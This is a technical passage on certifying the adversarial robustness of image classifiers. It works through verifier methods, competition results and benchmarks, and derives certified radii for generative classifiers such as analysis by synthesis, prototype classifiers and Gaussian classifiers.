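The bound is positive as long as r is below 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25. To reach this bound, x would have to be 1 − r in the first unit and 1 + r in the second. The method does not account for the fact that both units depend on the same x.

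A positive bound proves robustness, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum margin may still be positive. At r = 1, for instance, the interval bound is −1.5, but the true minimum is 0.5.

Calculating interval bounds takes little more than two passes through the network, but in deep networks the intervals can widen enormously. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) compared interval bounds with the lowest margins they could find by sampling. On 16 of 90 problems in a standard MNIST set, the interval bound was too low by at least 200,000 times the size of the sampled margin.

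### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. A ReLU whose input z cannot change sign is linear and needs no approximation. The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, whose input can have either sign. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, two straight lines enclose the ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord between the two ends of the range. Verifiers in the CROWN family start from the margin and go backwards through the network, replacing each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a single linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin everywhere in the box, and its minimum is easy to calculate.

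In the example, both ReLUs are active up to r = 1. The margin becomes (x + 1) − x − 0.5, x cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.5. Between r = 1 and r = 2, only ReLU(x) is unstable, with l = 1 − r and u = 1 + r. The margin subtracts this term, so the upper line applies:

m(x) ≥ x + 0.5 − (1 + r)(x − 1 + r)/(2r).

The right-hand side has slope (r − 1)/(2r), which is positive, so it is lowest at the left end, x = 1 − r. The chord is zero there, and the bound is 1.5 − r. The bound stays positive up to r = 1.5, the true radius.

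The relaxation is loose at some inputs. At r = 1.4 the chord lies 0.34 above the ReLU at x = 0, so the linear bound there is 0.16 although the true margin is 0.5. This error doesn't affect the final bound because the lowest margin is at the end of the range, where the chord touches the ReLU. In a large network, such errors can accumulate over thousands of unstable units, and the answer is again "unknown" when the bound is negative. Choosing a good α for every unit helps, but the gaps between certificates and attacks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier* suggest that methods that relax each ReLU separately are still limited.

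### Branch and bound

A complete verifier can settle every case if it has enough time. Branch and bound first calculates a quick bound for the whole box. If that bound is negative, the method splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. It discards the parts with a positive bound and splits the others again.

Splitting the input range improves even interval bounds. At r = 1.4, x runs from −0.4 to 2.4 and the interval bound is 0.6 − 2.4 − 0.5 = −2.3, which is too low to prove robustness. If we cut this range into seven pieces of length 0.4, the bound on every piece is 0.1, which proves robustness at this radius. Between 0 and 0.4, for example, the margin is at least 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1.

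Cutting the range of every pixel of an MNIST image into seven intervals would produce 7⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so verifiers for images usually split on the unstable ReLUs instead. The ReLU's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other, and the ReLU is linear in both. At r = 1.6, the margin is 0.5 throughout the branch with x ≥ 0. In the branch with x ≤ 0, the margin is x + 0.5, which drops to −0.1 at x = −0.6. This is an actual input with a different label, so the verifier returns it as a counterexample. Linear relaxation also gives a bound of −0.1 at this radius, but the bound alone doesn't show whether such an input exists.

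With k unstable ReLUs there can be 2ᵏ branches, so a complete verifier still returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or memory.

| Method | Certified radius in the example | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.25 | a radius |
| Interval propagation | 0.25 | "robust" or "unknown" for a given ε |
| Largest local gradient | 1.0 | a radius |
| Linear relaxation | 1.5 | "robust" or "unknown" for a given ε |
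| Branch and bound | 1.5 | "robust" or a counterexample for a given ε, "unknown" if it runs out of time or memory |

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it chooses the slopes α by gradient ascent and builds each branch's assumptions into the bounds. The verifier NeuralSAT borrows from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it learns a rule that excludes similar combinations later.

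The order of the splits greatly affects verification speed. Lookahead tries out possible splits before choosing one. Davis (2026) tested it in the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou and reports consistent speedups in both.

### From yes or no to a radius

A verifier tests one ε at a time. A classifier that is robust at one radius is also robust at every smaller one, so we can use binary search to approximate the largest radius the verifier can prove. In the example, suppose we search between 0 and 3.2 with a complete verifier. It finds a counterexample at 1.6 and proves robustness at 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4. After these four queries, we know the robust radius lies between 1.4 and 1.6, and each further query halves that range. With interval propagation, we have to treat "unknown" as a failure, and the search converges to 0.25.

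Bosman and colleagues applied this idea to the 12 MNIST networks mentioned earlier. The first 100 training images and the first 100 test images gave 2,301 pairs of a network and an image it classified correctly. For each pair, they searched 200 L-infinity radii from 0.001 to 0.399. They ran two queries in parallel, each limited to one hour of processor time, and stopped one when the other's result made it unnecessary. On the training images, finding one radius took on average about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time.

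Bosman and colleagues located the radius to within 0.002 for all but 61 of the 2,301 pairs. For those 61, timeouts or memory errors left a wider gap between the certified radius and the smallest known counterexample.

These distributions show that which network is more robust can depend on the chosen ε. At 0.012, one network was robust for every training image and another for 93 per cent, but at 0.04 the first was robust for 49 per cent and the second for 66 per cent. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Images that were robust in one network also tended to be robust in others, but the average rank correlation was only 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, so an image's radius in one network can't simply be used for another.

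The log-normal shape that 11 of the networks seemed to share is less certain. Each distribution had at most 100 images, so a test can easily miss a moderate departure from log-normality. When Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the architectures with two kinds of adversarial training, all four networks failed the log-normality test on the test images.

Adversarial training also made the radii harder to determine. For one small MNIST network, it raised the share of test images with an unresolved gap from 5 per cent to between 31 and 35 per cent. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier α,β-CROWN could not resolve any query for 30 per cent of the images after ordinary training and 62 per cent after adversarial training with projected gradient descent. Bosman and colleagues left the CIFAR-10 networks out of their further analysis.

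### Training a network to suit the bounds

Bounds depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The margin in the example can also be written as

m(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−x − 1).

Both versions give the same value at every x, so they have the same robust radius. But for r between 1 and 2, ReLU(−x) is now at most r − 1 and ReLU(−x − 1) is at least 0, so the interval bound is 1.5 − r. Interval propagation therefore certifies the full radius of 1.5, six times as much as before. The product of the layer norms is still 2, so the bound based on it still certifies only 0.25.

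Certified training aims for weights that make robustness easier to prove with bounds. At each step, it calculates bounds for the training images and constructs the worst case they allow, in which the correct class has a low score and the other classes have high scores. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the classification loss for this case. This training gives the network large margins and narrow ranges, so bounds that take little compute can be enough for a proof.

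Bosman and colleagues compared three versions of a small convolutional network on MNIST, each trained with a different method. One method, DiffAI, includes bounds on the network's possible outputs in the loss. They list it under adversarial training, but using such bounds in the loss is the principle of certified training. The average gap between the certified radius and the distance to a counterexample was 0.006 with DiffAI, 0.012 with ordinary training and 0.037 with training on attacked images. Verification also took less time with DiffAI.

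The better weights in the example leave the function, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, but in practice certified training also changes the function. A feature that depends on a small difference between two large signals may be useful for classification, but interval bounds add up the possible movement of both signals, so training tends to suppress the feature. Bosman and colleagues describe the usual loss of accuracy as significant and add that certified training takes a lot of computation and is often unstable. Even adversarial training, which requires no proof, reduced the clean accuracy of a residual network on CIFAR-10 from 88.4 to 66.8 per cent in their experiments. When training for a larger ε, it is also less clear that people would still give every image in the box the same label.

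### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Of the seven tools ranked in 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organizers scheduled the next competition for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon.

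The 25 benchmarks of 2025 differ widely in size. The following figures describe the problems set, which the tools did not necessarily solve:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
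| Image generators with a discriminator | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. The largest image generators have far more parameters than the CIFAR-100 networks, but only five of their inputs vary, and some of the VGG-16 problems alter a single pixel. Verification tools have improved greatly on small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, whose problems originally took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

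The transformers show the limits of L-infinity certificates on images. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible, and their clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are only 59.8 and 62.2 per cent. The task is to prove that they are robust at ε = 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by at most one brightness step.

At this radius, an L2 certificate can also prove robustness to L-infinity changes. Changing all 3,072 colour values by 1/255 produces a change with an L2 length of √3072/255, or about 55/255. The largest CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt, the network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a certified accuracy of 68.6 per cent at an L2 radius of 72/255, which covers every L-infinity change of 1/255. The conversion soon becomes useless for larger changes, because L-infinity radii of 2/255 and 8/255 require L2 radii of about 111/255 and 443/255.

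Not every entrant in the competition produces proofs. SobolBox, which came seventh, samples inputs and reports robustness with high confidence when it finds no violation. One of the methods in NNV, which came fifth, gives only probabilistic guarantees. A "robust" result from either method is a weaker guarantee than one from branch and bound.

### Problems with known answers

Most benchmarks do not come with the correct answers. When tools in VNN-COMP disagree, a claim that a property fails counts as correct if the tool making it supplies a valid counterexample. If all the tools wrongly report "robust", the error can go unnoticed. Two benchmarks in the 2025 competition address this problem. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples in every problem, and SAT ReLU encodes logical formulas with known answers.

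Troxell and colleagues built networks that are robust by construction. One of their designs uses pairs of units of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), which is never negative because b is greater than c. The worked example has the same structure, with b = 1 and c = 0. A verifier that bounds the two units separately may compute a negative lower bound for the difference, and the overall bound gets looser as the number of pairs grows. Other designs use layers that shrink every change to the input, or place the box just inside the exact robust radius.

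Five verifiers were tested on 225 problems from nine such designs, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The correct answer to every problem was "robust".

| Verifier | "Robust" | "Not robust" (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
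| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

None of the five verifiers solved all 46 problems with paired units. The best two solved 36, although a one-line argument proves robustness in every case. All five solved all 50 problems with shrinking layers. Whether a verifier fails thus depends heavily on whether the network's structure suits the bounds.

The verifiers solved between 35 and 47 of 90 MNIST problems from earlier competitions, with six minutes for each problem. PyRAT solved the most, with 47, while α,β-CROWN solved 41. The tests ran on CPUs, which put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it was designed for GPUs.

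Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances, the small errors that programs accept when comparing numbers. Some of these wrong answers made robust inputs look vulnerable when ε was 99.9 per cent of the exact robust radius. In a separate test with inputs that were not robust, they found a more dangerous bug in a verifier they do not name. To certify an image, the verifier has to rule out every rival class. One of its routines checked each rival but returned only the result for the last one, so it could report "robust" even after finding a successful rival. The developers have since fixed the bug.

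Some of the benchmark's labels are less certain than others. For the 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for a decision boundary inside the box, starting from 50 random points, and accepted each problem where they found none. This is good evidence of robustness but not proof. The labels for problems near the exact radius also depend on the accuracy of an optimisation program.

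### Rounding errors and the word "proof"

The bounds in this section are proved for networks that calculate with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so rounding can change a network's output. In exact arithmetic, the margin in the worked example is 0.5 for every positive x. But at x = 100,000,000, the usual 32-bit format rounds x + 1 to x, so the two ReLU terms cancel, the computed margin is −0.5, and the network outputs the other label. Pixel values are never that large, but smaller errors of the same kind occur whenever large terms nearly cancel inside a network.

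The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. If it reports a lowest margin of 0.0000001, the true value could be negative. A verifier can avoid this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that its ranges always contain the exact result. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic.

Even a perfect bound on the exact function may not hold for the running program, because two computers may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different margins. A strict proof must therefore allow for the rounding errors of the network in use. A counterexample is easier to check, because anyone can run the network on it. VNN-COMP runs each reported counterexample through a standard program and uses that program's output rather than the one the verifier reported.

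## Proofs from class models: analysis by synthesis and simpler generative classifiers

A verifier has to follow an image through every layer of a network, because each layer can amplify a small change. Some generative classifiers avoid this by using their networks only to generate candidate images for each class. The classifier compares the input with these candidates by ordinary distance, so the input never passes through a network. Changing the input by some amount changes its distance to any candidate by at most that amount. A few lines of algebra then give a certified radius, however complicated the networks are, provided the classifier finds the best candidate for each class.

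### How analysis by synthesis classifies an image

Schott and colleagues presented their analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS) at the ICLR conference in 2019. It consists of ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit in MNIST. A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an image into a few numbers called latents, and a decoder network, which produces an image from the latents. Each autoencoder has eight latents and was trained on images of a single digit, so the decoder for 7s produces slanted, narrow or thick 7s depending on the latents.

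ABS uses the encoders only during training. An encoder is an ordinary network, and small changes to an image can mislead it, so at test time the program searches for good latents directly. For each digit it tries 8,000 random points in the latent space, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. This adds up to 80,000 candidates and 500 gradient steps for every image. The score of class c is

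score_c(x) = max over z of { −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2s²) − ‖z‖² / 2 } + constant.

Here G_c(z) is the image that the decoder of class c produces from the latents z, and s is the model's standard deviation for each pixel around that image. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises unusual latents. The constant is the same for every class. This score is a simplified ELBO that uses the single best z instead of averaging over likely values.

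Bayes' rule alone can give a confident answer for an image that resembles no digit. Schott and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the likelihood of every class, which evens out the probabilities when all the likelihoods are tiny. This doesn't change the order of the classes, so it doesn't affect the guarantee.

A variant called Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and multiplies each class's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06 to improve accuracy. ABS and Binary ABS both have a clean accuracy of 99.0 per cent on MNIST.

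### The L2 guarantee

For a correctly classified image x, let z be the best latents for the right class, r the distance from x to the right class's reconstruction, and d the distance from x to the nearest image a rival class can generate. The perturbed image is x + δ, where δ has L2 norm ε.

1. The right class can still use its old latents z. Its reconstruction is then at most r + ε away, so its score is at least −(r + ε)²/(2s²) − ‖z‖²/2, plus the constant.
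2. Every image of the rival class is still at least d − ε away. Even with no penalty for unusual latents, the rival's score is at most −(d − ε)²/(2s²), plus the same constant. This holds as long as ε is no larger than d.
3. The right class stays ahead while the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. Multiplying both by 2s² turns this condition into (d − ε)² − (r + ε)² > s²‖z‖².
4. The ε² terms cancel when the squares are expanded, which leaves d² − r² − 2ε(d + r) > s²‖z‖².

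Solving for ε gives the radius against this rival:

radius = (d − r)/2 − s²‖z‖² / (2(d + r)).

The certified radius is the smallest result over all rival classes, or zero if that result is negative. Suppose the right reconstruction is 3 away from the input, the nearest rival image is 7 away, s is 1, and ‖z‖² is 8, which is the average for eight standard normal latents. The first term is 2 and the second is 8/20 = 0.4, so the radius is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

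Schott and colleagues derive the same two bounds in their equations 6 and 7, except that equation 6 counts a constant twice. Their equation 8, which is supposed to solve for the radius, does not follow from these bounds. Write ℓ for the right class's score and K for the part of the latent penalty that does not depend on z, and set the remaining constant to zero. The algebra gives

[d² + 2s²(ℓ + K)] / (2(d + r)),

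but the printed formula has d + ℓ − K in the numerator. It leaves d unsquared, omits the factor 2s² and has the wrong sign on K.

Suppose, for example, that the right class can generate only the number 0 and the rival only 0.4, with s = 1 and K = 0. The boundary is then at 0.2, so an input of 0.1 is 0.1 away from it. The correct formula gives 0.1, but the printed one gives 0.37, which is larger than the true distance and so is not a valid guarantee. Equations 6 and 7 are enough to compute the radius numerically without equation 8. Schott and colleagues do not state which formula they used for their published figures, so the error in the printed formula does not by itself show that those figures are wrong.

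### Why the certified radius is often too small

The main term, (d − r)/2, is half a margin, as in the rule for class scores with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The score here is minus the distance from the image to the nearest image a class can generate. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by one unit changes this distance by at most 1. Networks with orthogonal layers need a constraint on every layer to get the same constant. The ABS decoder needs no limit on its steepness, because its input is z rather than the image.

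However, the bound can be much smaller than the robust radius. Suppose each of two classes generates a single point, (0, 0) for the right class and (4, 0) for the rival, with no latent term. The boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, where the first coordinate is 2.

| Input | r | d | (d − r)/2 | Robust radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3) | 3.16 | 4.24 | 0.54 | 1 |
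| (1, 30) | 30.02 | 30.15 | 0.07 | 1 |

All three inputs are 1 away from the boundary, but the bound is exact only for the first. At (1, 3), the quickest way to increase r is to move directly away from (0, 0), and the quickest way to reduce d is to move directly towards (4, 0). These directions differ, so no single change can do both. Schott and colleagues note that using the same δ in both bounds might give a tighter result.

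The second coordinate represents anything in an image that neither class's generator can reproduce, such as a smudge or an odd flourish. It adds to both distances without favoring either class, but it shrinks the certified radius. Better generators would therefore increase the certified radius even if the decision boundary did not move.

Hein and Andriushchenko's gradient theorem avoids this loss in the example because it uses the gap between the two scores. With s = 1, the gap is (d² − r²)/2 = 8 − 4x₁, and its slope has magnitude 4 everywhere. At (1, 3) the gap is 4, so the theorem gives the exact radius, 4/4 = 1. A generative classifier with two such classes makes the same decisions as a linear discriminative one, so the methods for discriminative classifiers apply to it directly.

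Two further simplifications make the ABS bound smaller. The proof keeps the right class's latents fixed, although different latents may fit the altered image better. It also assumes that the rival class can have both the nearest image and the smallest latent penalty, although the nearest image may require unusual latents.

### What the search has to find

The proof treats d as the distance to the nearest image a rival can generate, and the search can only overestimate this distance. If the nearest rival image in the earlier example is 5 away but the search stops at one that is 7 away, the program reports a radius of 1.6 when the formula supports only 0.5. Errors in the right class's search matter less for the certificate, because step 1 holds for any latents.

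Schott and colleagues trust the search because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions, and because the search starts with 8,000 random points. But in eight dimensions, that many points cover the space only about as densely as a grid with three points along each dimension, which has 6,561 points. The gradient steps then improve only the best of the random points.

Schott and colleagues estimated the error of the published averages at 0.005, using ten runs with different random seeds. This small error shows that the averages are reproducible, but every run could still have missed the same narrow region of the latent space for some images. A verifier could in principle check this for each image, because it would only have to bound a decoder with eight inputs, and verification benchmarks already include image generators with five varying inputs.

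Even if d were exact, the guarantee could fail. The proof assumes the classifier always finds the best latents, but the deployed program starts a new search on each altered image. If this search misses the right digit's best latents, that digit's score will be too low, and the label may change within the certified radius. The guarantee for ABS therefore holds only if the search on the original image finds the nearest rival images and the search on every altered image within the radius works well enough to preserve the ranking.

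An encoder would remove the search but reintroduce a network whose sensitivity has to be bounded. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) derives distances in the input space within which the reconstruction stays similar to the original one. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) adds a training method that fixes such a guarantee in advance. Both guarantees concern only the reconstruction, so certifying a label would still require showing that the right class's reconstruction stays better than every other class's.

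### The L-infinity bound and the published figures

On MNIST, an L2 radius covers L-infinity changes of only up to 1/28 of its size, so Schott and colleagues derive a separate bound for L-infinity. Let a_i be the difference at pixel i between the right class's reconstruction and the image, and b_i the same difference for an image from the rival class. If every pixel moves by at most ε, the worst case adds ε to each |a_i| and subtracts up to ε from each |b_i|. The answer therefore stays the same as long as

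Σ (|a_i| + ε)² + s²‖z‖² < min over rival images of Σ max(0, |b_i| − ε)².

The largest such ε has no closed formula, because the best rival image can change with ε. A program has to try different values of ε and search the latent space again for each one. At the point (1, 0) in the two-class example, the condition gives a radius of 0.90, while the true L-infinity radius is 1.

The published appendix also has errors here. The right class's bound requires the minimum of 2δ_i a_i − δ_i² over all allowed δ_i, which is −(2ε|a_i| + ε²). The printed terms are never negative, which would mean that no change could lower the right class's score. They would give a radius of 3 at (1, 0), where a change of 1 is enough to reach the boundary. The printed bound for the rival uses the right class's reconstruction instead of the rival's, and one of its conditions reads "< ε" instead of "< −ε". Again, Schott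 and colleagues do not state whether their calculations used the printed formulas.

They report these bounds for the MNIST test set:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean L2 lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.690 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 0.601 |

For L-infinity, they report a median bound of 0.06. Converting the mean L2 bound of 0.690 would give only about 0.025, so deriving the L-infinity bound separately is worth the effort, although a mean and a median are not strictly comparable.

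The figure for Binary ABS has less support than the one for ABS, because the derivation includes neither the rounding of pixels nor the factors that multiply the scores, and Schott and colleagues do not show how they adapted the bound. Rounding breaks the rule that distances change by at most 1 per unit moved, since a pixel that moves from 0.499 to 0.501 jumps from 0 to 1. Rounding may also increase the true radius, because a change to a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1 has no effect until it reaches 0.5. A proof would have to account for both effects.

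They compare 0.690 with a mean guarantee of 0.48 that they attribute to Hein and Andriushchenko, though the origin of that number is uncertain. Even if 0.48 is right, ABS has the better guarantee only if its search succeeds, whereas the gradient theorem needs no such condition. The ABS bound is also far below the median attack distance of 2.3.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says that ABS is difficult to extend to data sets with many classes, since each class needs its own autoencoder and its own search. With the same settings, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would require eight million candidates and 50,000 gradient steps per image. The review also notes that Binary ABS does not work for colour images.

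### Prototypes instead of generators

If a class could generate only a short list of images, the program could compare the input with all of them and always find the nearest. A nearest-prototype classifier does this by storing a few examples, called prototypes, for each class and outputting the class of the closest one. With one prototype per class and L2 distance, it makes the same decisions as a generative classifier whose classes are equally common Gaussians with the same spread in all directions. However, training usually places the prototypes to separate the classes well, so they may not be good models of the data.

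Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove that an input's robust radius is at least half the difference between its distance to the nearest prototype of any wrong class and its distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class. This bound has the same form as the (d − r)/2 bound for ABS, but here both distances are exact. Saralajew and colleagues had proved it in 2020 for distances that come from a norm. Voráček and Hein's proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it also covers distances between objects that cannot be added or scaled like vectors.

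For L2 distances they use a sharper bound. The points equally far from two prototypes form a plane, and the distance from the input to this plane is

(d² − r²) / (2 × distance between the prototypes).

At (1, 3) in the two-class example this gives (18 − 10)/8 = 1, the exact radius. The simpler bound equals (d² − r²)/(2(d + r)). Since d + r is at least the distance between the two prototypes, this bound is exact only if the input lies on the line segment between them. The plane formula also covers changes measured in L1 or L-infinity, if the denominator uses the dual norm for the distance between the prototypes (L-infinity for L1, and L1 for L-infinity).

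A class with several prototypes can be more robust than a bound based only on the nearest prototype would show. If the right class has a second prototype at (2, 1), the answer for the earlier input (1, 0) changes only when the input moves closer to the rival at (4, 0) than to both prototypes of the right class. The input has to move 1.0 to be as close to the rival as to (0, 0), and 1.57 to be as close to the rival as to (2, 1). The shortest move that meets both conditions ends at (2.4, −0.7), so the robust radius is 1.57. The bound that uses only the nearest prototype, (0, 0), is still 1.0.

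Voráček and Hein therefore start with a bound based on the nearest prototype, which takes one distance calculation per prototype, and solve a larger optimisation problem only where that bound may not be exact. They also restrict pixel values to between 0 and 1. If the nearest point on the boundary is not a valid image, the attacker has to make a larger change, and the certified radius grows.

When the classifier uses L2 distance, the exact robust radius can be computed in polynomial time for input changes measured in L1, L2 or L-infinity. The same problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. If the classifier uses L-infinity distance instead, computing the exact radius is NP-hard in all three norms.

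On MNIST, Voráček and Hein report better L2 guarantees than neural networks had at the time, and better guarantees than randomized smoothing at large radii. On CIFAR-10, prototype classifiers that use pixel distances are not competitive. A photograph of a frog may be closer in L2 to an aeroplane on a green background than to another frog.

One remedy is to change the distance. LPIPS compares two images by the activity they cause in a fixed network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, cite Voráček and Hein, who used this distance and reached a clean accuracy of 80.3 per cent and a certified accuracy of 40.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained residual network had an accuracy of 71.6 per cent on clean images and 9.8 per cent under attack. These guarantees apply to changes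 of a limited LPIPS size, and a change that is tiny in pixels can be large in LPIPS, so they can't be compared with L2 certificates.

The other remedy is to train a network that turns the image into a list of features and to place the prototypes in this feature space. Khan and colleagues prove that if the features change by at most L per unit of change in the image, a certified radius of ε in feature space gives a certified radius of ε/L in the image. For example, a feature-space radius of 1 with L = 4 gives an image radius of 0.25.

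This rule again depends on the Lipschitz constant of a deep network, which ABS and pixel prototypes did not need. Khan and colleagues encourage a small constant by adding random noise to training images and penalising features that move too far. They describe the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified, because random samples can miss the direction in which the features change fastest. On MNIST, their combined model was about 52.9 per cent accurate under projected gradient descent at an L-infinity distance of 0.20, where the models without the constraint failed almost completely.

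### Gaussian classes in the features of a pretrained network

A prototype describes only the centre of a class, whereas a Gaussian distribution also describes how far the class spreads in each direction. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit one Gaussian per class and score a class by

−(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − log det Σ + 2 log π,

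where μ is the mean of the class, Σ its covariance matrix and π its share of the data. This is quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical generative method. The margin m is the difference between the two highest scores.

If the input moves by t, the margin is still at least m − 2ct − κt². The number c comes from the slope of the gap between the scores at the input, and κ limits how strongly the gap can curve downwards. It is zero if no rival's Gaussian is wider than the predicted class's Gaussian in any direction. Setting the expression to zero gives the certified radius:

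radius = m / (c + √(c² + κm)).

At (1, 3) in the two-class example, with a spread of 1 for both classes, m is 8, c is 4 and κ is 0, so the radius is again exactly 1.

The curvature κ matters when a rival class has a larger variance than the predicted class. Suppose the input is a single number and two equally common classes have means 0 and 4 and variances 1 and 4. At an input of 0, m is 5.39, c is 1 and κ is 0.75. The formula gives a radius of 1.66, which is the exact distance to the boundary. Without κ, it would give 2.69, a false guarantee. With several rival classes, the formula combines the smallest margin with the largest c and κ, even if they belong to different rivals, so the radius can be smaller than necessary.

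For photographs, Emmanouilidis and colleagues fit the Gaussians to the features of a pretrained image network, which they fine-tune so that each class looks roughly Gaussian. This gives a generative model of features rather than images. As with prototypes, the radius in feature space must be divided by the network's local Lipschitz constant.

Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant with CLEVER, which can set it too low, so the reported values are not strictly certified radii. The printed formula also multiplies only the square root in the denominator by this constant, but the derivation requires multiplying the whole denominator. With m = 8, c = 4, κ = 0 and a constant of 10, the printed formula gives a radius of 0.18 instead of the correct 0.10. The printed formula alone does not show how they calculated the reported figures.

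The theorem also includes a condition on how well the Gaussians fit the data. If the KL divergence between the real feature distribution and the fitted mixture is at most η, the certified accuracy on real data is at most √(η/2) below that on data from the mixture. A divergence of 0.02 can therefore lower certified accuracy by up to ten percentage points. This condition concerns the average over many images. The radius for one image depends only on the classifier's formula and the Lipschitz constant, so it holds even if the Gaussians fit the data badly.

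On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 90.1 per cent and these accuracies at three L2 radii, next to the best result among the earlier methods they list:

| L2 radius | Gaussian classes | Best earlier method listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet they report 45.7 per cent at radius 1.0 and 31.1 per cent at radius 2.0. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent at radius 1, but its Lipschitz constant comes from the network's design rather than an estimate. The difference at radius 1 may reflect better features, underestimated constants or both. The method is also slower than its formula suggests, taking 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 3.0 minutes for randomized smoothing in the same test.

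### Robustness to errors in the model

For generative classifiers, robustness can also mean tolerance to errors in the learned probabilities. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) leave the input unchanged and define a prediction's robustness value as the smallest error in these probabilities that would change the prediction. This addresses the risk that the training data were scarce or no longer represent the cases being classified.

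A naive Bayes classifier with two features illustrates the calculation. Classes A and B are equally common. The observed value of the first feature has probability 0.8 in class A and 0.3 in class B, and the observed value of the second has probability 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 for B, so the classifier predicts A.

Now allow every probability to be wrong by up to δ. The worst case lowers each factor for A and raises each factor for B. The prediction is safe as long as

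(0.5 − δ)(0.8 − δ)(0.7 − δ) > (0.5 + δ)(0.3 + δ)(0.4 + δ).

The two sides become equal at a δ of about 0.13, which is the robustness value. This example uses total variation distance to measure errors. Detavernier and De Bock also give formulas for two other measures of the difference between probability distributions.

Changing a single feature of this input is enough to change the prediction. If the first feature takes its other value, its probability is 0.2 in A and 0.7 in B, and the products become 0.07 for A and 0.14 for B. The robust radius of this input in the L0 norm is therefore 1, the smallest it can be. The robustness value of 0.13 does not limit how much the input can change before the prediction does, so a value of this kind is not a certified radius, even though its calculation also rests on a proof.

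A generative forest averages many decision trees, each of which represents a joint distribution of the features and the class. Detavernier and De Bock vary the weights at the trees' branches by up to a given size. They start at the leaves, where they calculate how much the predicted class leads a rival, and work up to the root. At each branch they give as much weight as the limit allows to the side with the smaller lead. If the result at the root is positive for every rival, the prediction is robust to errors of that size. They repeat this for different sizes to find the smallest one that can change the prediction.

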